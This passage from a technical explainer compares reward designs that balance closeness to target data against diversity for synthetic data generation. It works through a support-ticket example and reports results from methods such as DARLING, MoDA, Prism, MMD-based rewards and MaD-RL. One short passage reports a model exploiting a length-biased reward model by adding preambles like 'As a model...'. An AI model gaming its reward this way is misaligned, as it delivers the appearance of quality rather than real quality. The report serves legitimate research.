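A high diversity score can also hide repetition. DARLING trained Llama-3.1-8B on general requests with a reward for quality and for varied four-word sequences. Its measure of varied wording rose from 93.9% to 95.6%, but the average number of answers with distinct meanings fell from 5.28 to 3.59. The word-sequence reward probably didn't cause this loss, since training on quality alone reduced the number further, to 2.08. It offset part of the collapse that the quality reward produced, but the wording score didn't show the rest. When the classifier that compares meanings replaced the word-sequence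 score in the reward, the number was 5.49.

Embedding distance can be misleading too. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained one version of their story model with average cosine distance instead of their own diversity reward. The distance between stories rose from 0.125 in the original model to 0.230, but the share of possible narrative styles in each set stayed at 0.54. Diversified DPO, another method they tested, had the highest distance of any model (0.236), but only 1.7% of its stories were complete. Human raters gave its sets 2.95 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 3.87 for the researchers' main method, which had a distance of 0.226. The stories' poor quality may have influenced those ratings. Human-written stories for the same prompts were 0.297 apart, so a large distance isn't a fault in itself.

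Drift and hidden repetition need different fixes. A closeness score would give recipes a low reward, but it wouldn't detect repetition that the diversity score misses. A thousand password complaints in different words would score well on both closeness and variety of four-word sequences, but the sorting model would still be trained on only one kind of ticket.

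## Combining the two scores

Many rewards combine closeness and diversity scores because closeness alone doesn't detect repetition and diversity alone doesn't detect irrelevance. A designer can add the scores, multiply them, reward diversity only when an output is close enough to the target data, or alternate between the two scores. Different methods can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

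Suppose a generator whose output roughly matches the target writes two more texts. The first, a recipe, has a closeness to the target of 0.10 and an average distance of 0.90 from the generator's other output. The second, a password complaint, has a closeness of 0.79 and an average distance of 0.20.

| Method | Reward | Recipe | Password complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | closeness + distance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
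| Product | closeness × distance | 0.09 | 0.158 |
| Gate at 0.4 | distance if closeness is at least 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The recipe gets a slightly higher reward than the complaint under the sum, but a lower one under the product and the gate. Under alternation, which of the two gets the higher reward depends on which score is in use at the time.

Distances change as the output changes, so a single comparison doesn't show where training ends. Each kind's share of the output stops changing when every kind the generator still writes earns the same reward and no other kind would earn more. The next table gives these final shares for the tickets, assuming no KL penalty and measuring distance against everything the generator currently writes.

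| Reward | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target proportions | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Sum, distance weighted 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, distance weighted 2 | 40% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| Product | 47% | 34% | 19% | 0 |
| Gate at 0.4 | 32% | 32% | 37% | 0 |

### Weighted sum

A weighted sum combines the two scores as closeness + w × distance, and the designer has to choose w. With a weight of 0.5, export requests (C) disappear. With a weight of 2, almost a fifth of the output is recipes (X). A weight in between reproduces the target exactly, and the next section explains why.

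Under GRPO, a score's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group. If closeness varies by 0.02 among a group's outputs and distance varies by 0.2, equal weights give distance about ten times the influence. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding the scores corrects this, but it also enlarges trivial differences, just as GRPO does when it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

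A sum also lets a large enough distance compensate for any lack of closeness, which is how the recipe came out ahead.

### Product

Multiplying the two scores keeps the reward near zero when either score is near zero. It requires no weight, and scaling either score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. In the ticket example, rewarding the product eliminates recipes, but the generator still produces almost twice as many export requests as the target.

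Multiplying the two scores protects against irrelevant text, such as recipes, only if that text has a closeness near zero. If the embedding model gave recipes a similarity of 0.2 to every ticket, the recipe would score 0.20 for closeness and 0.80 for distance. Its product would then be 0.160, higher than the password complaint's 0.158.

Collapse also weakens the product's protection against off-target text. When eight of the last ten tickets are password complaints, one is a billing question and one is an export request, another complaint scores 0.087 and a recipe scores 0.090. A billing question would score 0.294, so the generator would get a much higher reward for writing one, which would help it recover from collapse. But if a GRPO group contains only complaints and a recipe, training reinforces the recipe.

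Multiplying the scores also works only if neither is ever negative. Some reward models give poor answers negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by a higher diversity score lowers the reward.

### DARLING: quality multiplied by diversity

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, each DARLING update for general requests works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each prompt.
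2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
3. A classifier decides whether each pair of answers has the same meaning.
4. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it in meaning.
5. The reward is quality times diversity, and GRPO updates the model without dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains five password complaints, a billing question, an export request and a recipe. Each complaint differs from three of the other seven texts, so its diversity score is 3/7, while the other three texts score 1. With mean similarity in place of quality, the rewards are 0.34 for each complaint, 0.64 for the billing question, 0.46 for the export request and 0.10 for the recipe. The recipe gains nothing from being especially unlike the tickets, because the classifier records only whether two texts differ. The classifier agreed with human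 judges on 78 of 100 held-out pairs.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts and compared multiplying the two scores with adding them. Before adding the scores, they standardised each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The win rates in the table are the percentages of comparisons that the model won, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard, creative writing | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
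|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 |
| Quality + diversity | 5.23 | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 |
| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 |

Both combinations kept the number of distinct answers close to its original level, which training on quality alone did not. The product had only a small advantage over the sum. It produced 0.26 more distinct answers and scored two points higher on AlpacaEval, but the sum scored slightly higher on both parts of ArenaHard. The main argument for the product is convenience, since it needs no weight or rescaling.

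With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, quality-only training reduced the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26. These experiments rewarded the quality of answers to users rather than closeness to target data. They show that a combined reward can prevent the loss of diversity that a per-example reward causes, but not that the output would match the target data's proportions.

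### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

Leaving out GRPO's division had a much larger effect than choosing a product over a sum. The product reward yielded 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it. The AlpacaEval win rate also rose from 51.6% to 55.2%, while the creative-writing score stayed about the same. Removing the division was not enough by itself, since quality-only training without it yielded only 2.28 distinct answers.

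The paper explains this by treating a reward model's score as true quality plus noise. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and the division enlarges it. In the paper's maths experiments, where the reward came from an exact check, the division made little difference.

A closeness score based on embeddings is more like the noisy reward model than the maths check, so it is likely to have the same problem.

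### Gate

When quality can only be 0 or 1, multiplying it by the diversity score has the same effect as gating on it, because a wrong answer gets no reward however unusual it is. To gate on a continuous score, the designer has to choose a threshold. If the score is mean similarity, the threshold for the tickets must be above 0.10 to exclude recipes and no higher than 0.46 to admit export requests. A threshold is easier to set for the nearest-example score because every genuine kind of ticket scores 1.

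With a simple gate, a text that passes gets no extra reward for being closer to the target data. The generator therefore moves towards the most unusual texts that still pass, and in the ticket example it writes more export requests than anything else. If no output in a group passes, every reward is zero and GRPO gets no training signal.

MoDA, the method from *Forty Shades of Blue* that gives the model numbered roles, avoids the second problem by keeping a separate quality reward:

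reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × diversity + penalties.

The gate is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The penalties are negative amounts for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. The quality reward rises with the reward model's score and levels off only well above the threshold, so the model can still learn from failing responses.

MoDA sets the threshold separately for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses to the prompt, and the reward model scores them. The threshold is

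lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. The threshold adjusts to how well the original model could do on that prompt, but it can exclude rare kinds of ticket when the score is mean similarity. For example, if the original model responds to a general request with three password complaints, a billing question and an export request, the threshold is 0.51 and the export request falls below it. Using a separate prompt for each kind of ticket would avoid this.

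The researchers compared the gate with weighted sums on Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, with and without the role prompts, and the average embedding distance between responses to open-ended requests.

| Reward | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, role prompts | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, diversity weighted 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
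| Sum, diversity weighted 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weighted 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, diversity weighted 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a diversity weight of 10 or more, the sum produced responses that were very different from one another but nearly useless when the model used its roles. The gate prevented this even with a weight of 100. Its advantage over the sum with a weight of 1 was smaller: 3.6 points of accuracy with role prompts and 0.05 of embedding distance. The researchers tried no weights between 1 and 10, so a better-tuned sum might have come closer. The gate is easier to set up than a sum because it still works with a large diversity weight.

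A gate cannot correct errors in the score it depends on. MoDA's reward model favoured long responses, and a version trained from GLM-4-9B learned to add preambles such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, fell from 4.1 before training to 2.7 after. Removing the preambles raised it to 3.3.

A gate can also select training pairs for DPO. DivPO, a method compared with DARLING, marks the most diverse of the high-quality answers as preferred and the least diverse as rejected. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 4.34 distinct answers and had a 43.5% AlpacaEval win rate. Both figures were below DARLING's, but the two methods also used different training algorithms.

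### Prism: rewarding neglected clusters at suitable difficulty

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) introduces Prism, which uses both a gate and a product. Prism builds on R-Zero, the generator-and-solver system that R-Diverse also modified. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, while Prism tracks which areas of mathematics the generator has neglected over the whole run.

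1. Before training, an embedding model converts about 12,500 real problems from the MATH dataset into vectors. A clustering algorithm divides them into 128 clusters, whose centres then stay fixed.
2. As in R-Zero, the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer, p, serves as an estimate of difficulty.
3. A question with p below 0.5 or above 0.9 earns nothing. Otherwise, its difficulty score is 1 − |p − 0.75| / 0.4, which is highest when three quarters of the attempts agree.
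4. The program assigns the question to the cluster with the nearest centre and calculates rarity = exp(−visits to that cluster / average visits per cluster).
5. The reward is difficulty score × (1 + 5 × rarity).
6. After each batch, each cluster's visit count becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the number of new questions in the cluster.

A question of ideal difficulty scores 6 in an unvisited cluster, 2.84 in a cluster with an average number of visits, and 1.03 in one with five times the average. A question with p = 0.5 scores at most 2.25, even in an unvisited cluster. The rarity bonus can therefore outweigh moderate differences in difficulty, but it cannot make up for failing the gate.

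Suppose each kind of ticket is a cluster and the visit counts are in the ratio 8:1:1. If all the tickets pass the gate with the highest score, a password complaint earns 1.45 and a ticket of either other kind earns 4.70. A recipe cannot create its own cluster, because the centres come from real tickets, so there is no extra reward for moving ever further off target. However, the program would still assign the recipe to a real cluster, possibly a rare one, so a ticket generator would also need a closeness gate. The rarity bonus also encourages equal numbers of each kind rather than the target's proportions.

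Mishra trained R-Zero and Prism from Qwen3-4B-Base for four iterations and measured how widely their questions spread over the clusters.

| Generator | Clusters used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's largest cluster held 951 questions, almost all asking for the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Prism covered more of the clusters than the untrained model. But the reward and the measurement used the same embedding model and clusters, so some of the improvement could come from the generator learning to fit that measure. Mishra acknowledges that an independent measure would strengthen the result.

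Prism's trained solver also outperformed R-Zero's on all seven maths benchmarks. It scored 61.3% on AMC, compared with 57.3% for R-Zero's, 56.6% compared with 52.9% on Minerva Math, and 16.8% compared with 13.4% on AIME 2024. In a comparison that included four other systems, Prism had the highest score on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was AIME 2025, where it scored 12.9% and SPICE, which writes questions from retrieved documents, scored 19.1%.

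Prism makes one other change to R-Zero. At each iteration, it starts the generator from the latest solver, whereas R-Zero continues from the previous generator. The next table separates the two changes and varies the weight of the rarity bonus, using MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| R-Zero | 79.60% |
| Rarity bonus only, weight 5 | 80.46% |
| New starting point only | 79.12% |
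| Both changes, weight 1 | 78.32% |
| Both changes, weight 3 | 79.80% |
| Both changes, weight 5 | 81.02% |
| Both changes, weight 8 | 78.80% |

With weights of 1 and 8, Prism scored below R-Zero, so it still needed tuning even though it multiplies the scores and adds a gate. The exact ranking is uncertain, though, because with 500 problems and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap between R-Zero and the best version. The consistent improvement across seven benchmarks is stronger evidence for Prism as a whole than these ablations are for any one component or weight.

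The experiment was also too short to show much about the decaying counts. The generator trained for only 24 updates, during which the initial counts lost about a fifth of their weight. In a longer run, old visits would count for less, and the generator could return to a cluster it had once overused. The extra computation added 2.4 minutes to an iteration that otherwise took 145.

### Earlier methods in evolutionary computation

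The search for solutions that are both good and different is older than language models. Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computation, resembles a reward for diversity alone, because it selects candidates for their distance from behaviours it has already found and ignores how well they perform. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible solutions into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best solution found in each cell. A candidate competes only with the solution already in its cell, so a common kind cannot displace a rare one. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) extends this by keeping several solutions per cell that make different trade-offs between objectives. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024)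 adds a trained model that generates candidates with requested features. Mishra compares Prism's reward with MAP-Elites, but Prism has no archive of solutions. MAP-Elites can keep a rare solution after the search stops producing others like it, whereas a reward has to keep the generator producing that kind.

### Alternating between rewards

A designer can also reward one score at a time, choosing closeness with probability q and diversity with probability 1 − q. In reinforcement learning with small updates and unscaled rewards, this has the same average effect as rewarding q × closeness + (1 − q) × diversity. It then has the same weaknesses as a weighted sum, with q as the weight to tune.

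The result can be different when a model repeatedly retrains on selected outputs. Falahati and colleagues study this process, which they call pluralistic curation. To select each training example, they draw a pool of candidates from the current model and choose one of two rewards at random. They then pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(reward) and retrain the model on the selected examples. With a large pool and perfect retraining, the probability of a text x changes in each round to

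new p(x) = p(x) × [q exp(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x)) / Z₂],

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂).

If each reward has its own region of high-scoring texts, each selection mostly reinforces one region. Under the paper's assumptions, texts outside both regions disappear, and the first region's share approaches q as the rewards become better separated. The share is less certain when the rewards overlap. If q is 0.5 and each reward gives texts in the other's region at most 10% as much weight as texts in its own, the first region's share must end up between 44% and 56%. If the two regions are very close together, the model can converge to a single compromise.

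Keeping two modes doesn't guarantee that both are useful. Suppose r₁ is a ticket's average similarity to a fixed target sample and r₂ is its average distance from that sample. With q = 0.5, the formula leads to output that is half password complaints and half recipes, with no billing questions or export requests. In an equally weighted sum, the two scores would cancel out and leave the proportions unchanged. The theory assumes fixed per-example rewards, so it doesn't cover a diversity score that depends on the current output.

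A more promising use would be to alternate between three closeness scores, one for each genuine kind of ticket, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The theory predicts that the output would approach the target's proportions if the scores separated the kinds clearly. The designer would need to know those proportions and have labelled examples of each kind.

Experiments suggest that the rarer kinds could still disappear. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, Falahati and colleagues found that the final shares closely followed q, even when q was 0.1. They then retrained an image generator for 25 rounds with rewards for two classes of image and measured the entropy of the classes in its output, which is zero when every image belongs to one class. The entropy was 1.10 with q = 0.5 but only 0.04 with q = 0.3, although a 30:70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The generator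 had almost stopped producing the class it was rewarded for 30% of the time, so export requests, rewarded only 10% of the time, could be even more likely to disappear.

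## Rewarding a match to the whole target distribution

When a reward gives equal weight to closeness to the target data and distance from other generated examples, a generator scores highest by matching the target's exact proportions. This works because the sum of the two comes from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the gap between two whole distributions. A designer can also start from a different measure of the gap and derive each example's reward from it.

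### How MMD contains both scores

MMD compares two distributions using only the similarities between examples drawn from them. Its square is

MMD²(g, p) = Σ g(i) g(j) s(i, j) + Σ p(i) p(j) s(i, j) − 2 Σ g(i) p(j) s(i, j),

where g(i) is the share of kind i in the generator's output, p(i) is its share in the target, s(i, j) is the similarity between kinds i and j, and the sums run over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity between two generated tickets, and the second is the average similarity between two target tickets. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated ticket and a target ticket.

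For a generator that writes only password complaints (A), MMD² is 1 + 0.712 − 1.58 = 0.132. For one that matches the target, it is 0.712 + 0.712 − 1.424 = 0.

The generator cannot change the second term. Lowering MMD² therefore means maximising

J(g) = 2 × (mean similarity to the target) − (mean similarity within the output).

The reward for a single example follows from how J changes when the generator writes slightly more of one kind:

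1. The first part of J changes at a rate of twice that kind's mean similarity to the target.
2. The similarity within the output changes at a rate of twice that kind's mean similarity to the output, because the kind can be either member of a pair.
3. Dropping the common factor of 2 leaves

reward(x) = mean similarity to the target − mean similarity to the generator's output.

The first part of the reward is the mean closeness score. The second part, which is subtracted from the first, is one minus the average distance from the output. The reward therefore equals closeness + distance − 1, and the constant does not affect training.

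If every ticket is A, the rewards are −0.21 for A, +0.14 for billing questions (B), +0.06 for export requests (C) and 0 for recipes (X). Training would favour B most, and B's reward would fall as it became more common. Once the output matches the target, all four rewards are zero and changing the proportions would not improve J. However, while the generator is collapsed, a recipe scores higher than a password complaint, so a group containing only those two would reinforce the recipe. The product of the two scores also had this weakness.

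MMD can also be defined as the largest possible difference between a function's average on the output and its average on the target, when the similarity measure limits how sharply the function can vary. The function that achieves this difference is called the witness function. It is proportional to an example's mean similarity to the output minus its mean similarity to the target, so it is high for examples the generator writes too often. The reward above is the negative of the witness function.

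### Changing the weight on closeness

Suppose the designer puts a weight w on closeness and maximises

J(g) = 2w × (mean similarity to the target) − (mean similarity within the output).

The table shows the best output for several weights, with no KL penalty.

| w | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 23% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 29% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
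| 1.2 | 66% | 30% | 5% | 0 |
| 1.37 | 71% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3.33 or more | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With w = 0, the optimum is the diversity-only mix from the earlier section. Between 0 and 1, it is a blend of that mix and the target:

g = w × target + (1 − w) × diversity-only mix.

This blend is the optimum because it gives every kind the same reward. Every kind has a similarity of 0.43 to the diversity-only mix, so its similarity to the blend is w × closeness + (1 − w) × 0.43. Subtracting that similarity from w × closeness leaves −(1 − w) × 0.43, which is the same for A, B, C and X.

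Above w = 1, the formula would give recipes a negative share, so they drop out. Export requests disappear near w = 1.37 and billing questions at w = 3.33. Too little weight on closeness therefore causes drift, by producing recipes, and too much causes collapse, by removing rare kinds. A 10% error in the weight does limited damage. At w = 0.9 the output contains 4% recipes, and at w = 1.1 it contains 7% export requests instead of 10%.

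At w = 1, the optimum matches the target exactly only if both scores use the same similarity function on the same scale. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding them, as DARLING's sum did, changes the weight as the output changes. A KL penalty also moves the optimum away from the target, unless the reference model already matches it.

### The choice of similarity function

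A similarity function used in this way is called a kernel. With cosine similarity and embeddings of length 1, MMD² is the squared distance between the average vector of the output and the average vector of the target. Two quite different distributions can have the same average, which makes MMD² zero. In the ticket example, only the target mix of the four kinds has the target's average, but a real generator can also write texts between those kinds, so it could match the average without matching the distribution.

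A Gaussian kernel, exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²), removes this ambiguity because its MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. With this kernel, the closeness part of the reward is the density score from the earlier section. The table compares the two kernels on the tickets, including the ticket that blends all three requests and lies at the centre of the target data.

| Output | MMD², cosine | MMD², Gaussian with σ = 0.5 |
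|---|---|---|
| Target proportions | 0 | 0 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Only A | 0.132 | 0.226 |
| Only the blended ticket | 0.024 | 0.334 |

When MMD uses cosine similarity as its kernel, a generator that repeats one blended ticket appears closer to the target than one that writes 80% genuine password complaints and 20% billing questions that are also genuine. Two texts whose vectors lie on opposite sides of the average could even reach an MMD of zero without resembling any real ticket. With a Gaussian kernel, the generator that repeats the blended ticket ranks last.

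In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of kernel in training. Diffusion language models generate text by repeatedly refining a noisy draft, and the researchers wanted good text in fewer steps. They used a frozen copy of a pretrained model to embed each position in the text. On school maths problems, the Gaussian kernel applied to these embeddings gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of steps, although its advantage was modest for models that refine vectors rather than words. They note that results depend on the bandwidth σ and the choice of embeddings.

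They also removed the term that penalises similarity among generated texts, leaving only the term that attracts them to real texts. Models that refine words became less accurate, and models that refine vectors collapsed rapidly. The ticket example predicts this outcome for a closeness reward alone, though the experiment measured maths accuracy and text quality rather than coverage of the target's modes.

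### Matching free text

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, applied the same reward to an ordinary language model. They cut a real text at some point and had the model write several continuations, each eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the model turned the continuations into vectors. The reward for a continuation was

2 × similarity to the real continuation − 2 × average similarity to the other generated continuations.

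This is the MMD reward with a linear kernel, with only one real continuation to represent the target for each prompt. In their main experiments, the researchers also rescaled the vectors to keep a few directions from dominating, so the reward matches the formula only approximately.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. For comparison, they trained one model directly on the real solutions and rewarded another for passing unit tests. The table includes cross-entropy on held-out solutions, which is lower when the model gives them a higher probability.

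| Training | Accuracy, one answer | Correct at least once in 16 attempts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Real solutions | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Unit-test reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Matching reward | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

The matching reward equalled or slightly exceeded the unit-test reward on accuracy without checking whether any program worked. The two rewards differed more on cross-entropy, which more than doubled under the unit-test reward but fell under the matching reward. Part of that fall is explained by a separate cross-entropy term that the matching objective could include, but cross-entropy still fell to about 0.25 without it.

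Jelassi and colleagues also varied the balance between the two parts of the reward by multiplying the diversity part by a factor α, which is equivalent to a closeness weight of w = 1/α. Setting α to 0.5 corresponds to w = 2 in the ticket table, and setting it to 0 rewards only closeness. They point out that the true distribution is optimal only when α = 1. Without a cross-entropy term in the objective, cross-entropy fell steadily at α = 1 but diverged at 0.5 and 0. Adding the term prevented the divergence.

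The lower values of α also brought the average vectors together faster, even in settings where cross-entropy worsened, so a designer who monitored only the distance between averages would have missed the problem. These experiments used short continuations of existing text, so they support equal weights but don't show whether a generator of whole examples would reproduce a target's proportions.

### Dividing a group's score among its members

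A designer might instead score a whole group of outputs on how well the group matches the target, and give every output in it that score. If each prompt has only one group, every advantage is then zero, as explained in the first section.

*Sample What You Say* tested a way around this by having a model draw samples from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as a biased coin or a set of survey answers. For each prompt, the model wrote 256 outputs, split into four groups of 64. Each group's score was its total variation distance from the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's share in the group and its share in the target. Every output received its group's score relative to the average of the four groups.

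This produced a training signal but little learning. On most of the training distributions, the median distance was 0.55 both before and after training. The score doesn't distinguish a useful output from a harmful one in the same group. It is also biased, because a finite group rarely matches the target even when the generator does. Ten tickets drawn from the true target are on average 0.15 away from it by this measure. For some targets, a generator that never writes the rarest outcomes has a lower expected distance than one that samples perfectly.

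Scores shared by a whole batch can work in other settings. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues gave each small batch of generated texts one MMD score, compared several batches for the same input, and got better models. Their estimate of MMD² was unbiased, unlike the total variation score.

*Sample What You Say* replaces the shared score with a reward based on the witness function. Similarity is 1 for two identical outcomes and 0 for any others, so the reward for output i depends only on counts:

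reward = 2 × (target share of its outcome − share of that outcome among the other outputs).

In the group of eight A tickets, one B and one C, each A is compared with the other nine tickets, seven of which are A, so its reward is 2 × (0.6 − 0.78) = −0.36. B gets 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6 and C gets 0.2. If the count included the ticket being scored, C would make up exactly 10% of the group, its target share, and its reward would be zero.

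On the same training distributions, this reward reduced the median distance to 0.13. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. On five families of distributions that the model had not trained on, the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Supervised training on the stated probabilities reduced this error to 0.41, but scores on an instruction-following test fell by 23 points, while they rose slightly with the witness reward.

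The size of the reward also mattered. When the researchers kept only its sign, training worked about as well on most distributions, but on those with many rare outcomes the median distance ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64 outputs, an outcome with a target share of 0.1% is either absent from the other 63 or already too common, so the sign of its reward does not indicate whether its target is 0.1% or 1%.

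These results apply to a stated list of possible outcomes. The paper leaves free text, with a kernel that compares meanings, to future work.

### Turning other divergences into rewards

MMD is one of several ways to measure a mismatch. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for computing rewards when a program can sort outputs into categories. The designer chooses a divergence between the target shares p and the output shares g. Each category's reward is the negative of the rate at which the divergence changes as that category's output share grows. Adding the same constant to every category's reward doesn't change the expected update, because the shares always add up to 1.

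The next table gives four rewards from this recipe. The last three columns show each reward's values when the generator writes 80% A, 19% B and 1% C.

| Divergence | Reward for category k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | p(k) − g(k) | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Forward KL | p(k)/g(k) − 1 | −0.25 | 0.58 | 9.00 |
| Reverse KL | log p(k) − log g(k) | −0.29 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log[(p(k) + g(k)) / 2g(k)] | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

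L2 is half the sum of the squared differences in shares, so up to a constant factor it is MMD² with a kernel that is 1 for identical items and 0 otherwise. Forward KL here averages the log ratio of the shares over the target, and reverse KL averages it over the output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric.

All four rewards are zero for every category when the output matches the target, but they differ widely in how much they reward underrepresented categories. C has fallen to a tenth of its target share, yet its L2 reward is smaller than B's. C's L2 reward cannot exceed 0.10, whereas its forward KL reward grows without limit as C becomes rarer.

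The difference is even larger in the simplified model of training from the section on closeness, where each update is proportional to an outcome's share. The upward push on C is about 0.002 with L2 and 0.09 with forward KL. L2's push therefore weakens as a kind of ticket begins to disappear.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) had earlier introduced a reward of this type, called GAPO, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. GAPO gives an output less reward the more often its answer appears in the group, and aims for equal shares of each answer. Kulkarni and colleagues show that, when every output is valid, GAPO's reward is the L2 reward with a uniform target. For the tickets, it would aim for a third of each genuine kind instead of the target's proportions. Anschel and colleagues found that GAPO made answers to open-ended prompts more varied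 without lowering accuracy on standard tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

The Jensen–Shannon reward is closely related to the discriminator described earlier. If D is the probability that a perfect discriminator assigns to an example being real, then −log(1 − D) equals twice the Jensen–Shannon reward plus a constant. Retraining the discriminator after every update therefore approximately rewards a match to the whole distribution. This method doesn't need categories, but it brings back the instability of adversarial training.

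Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, applied divergences to whole texts instead of categories. Their target was the filtered model from the section on closeness, which keeps only the reference model's correct answers. They used α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The reward for text x is

[(p(x)/g(x))^(1 − α) − 1] / (1 − α),

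with a cap to stop extreme ratios from dominating an update.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Low values of α gave the highest chance of finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, while high values gave the highest chance of success on a single attempt. This trade-off shows that the choice of divergence still matters when the model cannot match its target perfectly.

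This method needs p(x), the probability of each text under the target distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues could calculate it because their target came from a language model. A company that has only real tickets cannot calculate the probability of a new one. To use a divergence such as KL, it would have to sort tickets into categories or train another model. MMD needs only the real tickets and a similarity function.

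### Matching a set of languages

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the four divergences on tasks with five categories. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to solve maths problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, or programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The prompts did not specify which language to use. One target distribution gave each language 20%. The other, called the peaked target, excluded two of the model's main languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and gave a third to each of the rest.

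The untrained model answered almost everything in English or Python, so reinforcement learning would have had no other languages to reward. The researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five. They then ran GRPO with 16 answers per problem and a KL penalty with a beta of 0.04. The main reward was

a × correctness + (1 − a) × matching reward,

with a between 0.55 and 0.90. Correctness takes the place of closeness here, and the matching reward depends only on the language of the answer.

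When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the model moved away from its nearly equal starting shares of each language, even though the reward did not depend on language. It concentrated on Chinese for GSM8K (school maths), Spanish for MATH (competition maths) and Python for CodeContests (programming). With the uniform target, every version with a matching reward stayed closer to equal shares than the best run without one.

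The next table compares L2 with reverse KL on the peaked target. It measures the final mismatch by Jensen–Shannon divergence, where zero is a perfect match and 0.69 is the maximum. The accuracy range covers all four divergences and both targets. The figures for the matching rewards are medians over runs with different weights and random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy with matching | Mismatch, L2 | Mismatch, reverse KL |
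|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.095 | 0.006 |

Rewarding a match to the target distribution lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with training on correctness alone. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the target requires languages in which the model is weaker. The researchers couldn't measure that part separately, because each model chose which problems to answer in which language. Accuracy after matching ranged from 0.2 points below the fine-tuned starting point to 10.4 points above it.

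L2 gave the worst fit to the peaked target on all three tasks, which is consistent with its weak response to rare categories. The ranking of the other three is less clear. In a simpler test, where the model could give any of five correct answers (for example, when asked to name an ocean), forward KL gave the closest fit. The weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence.

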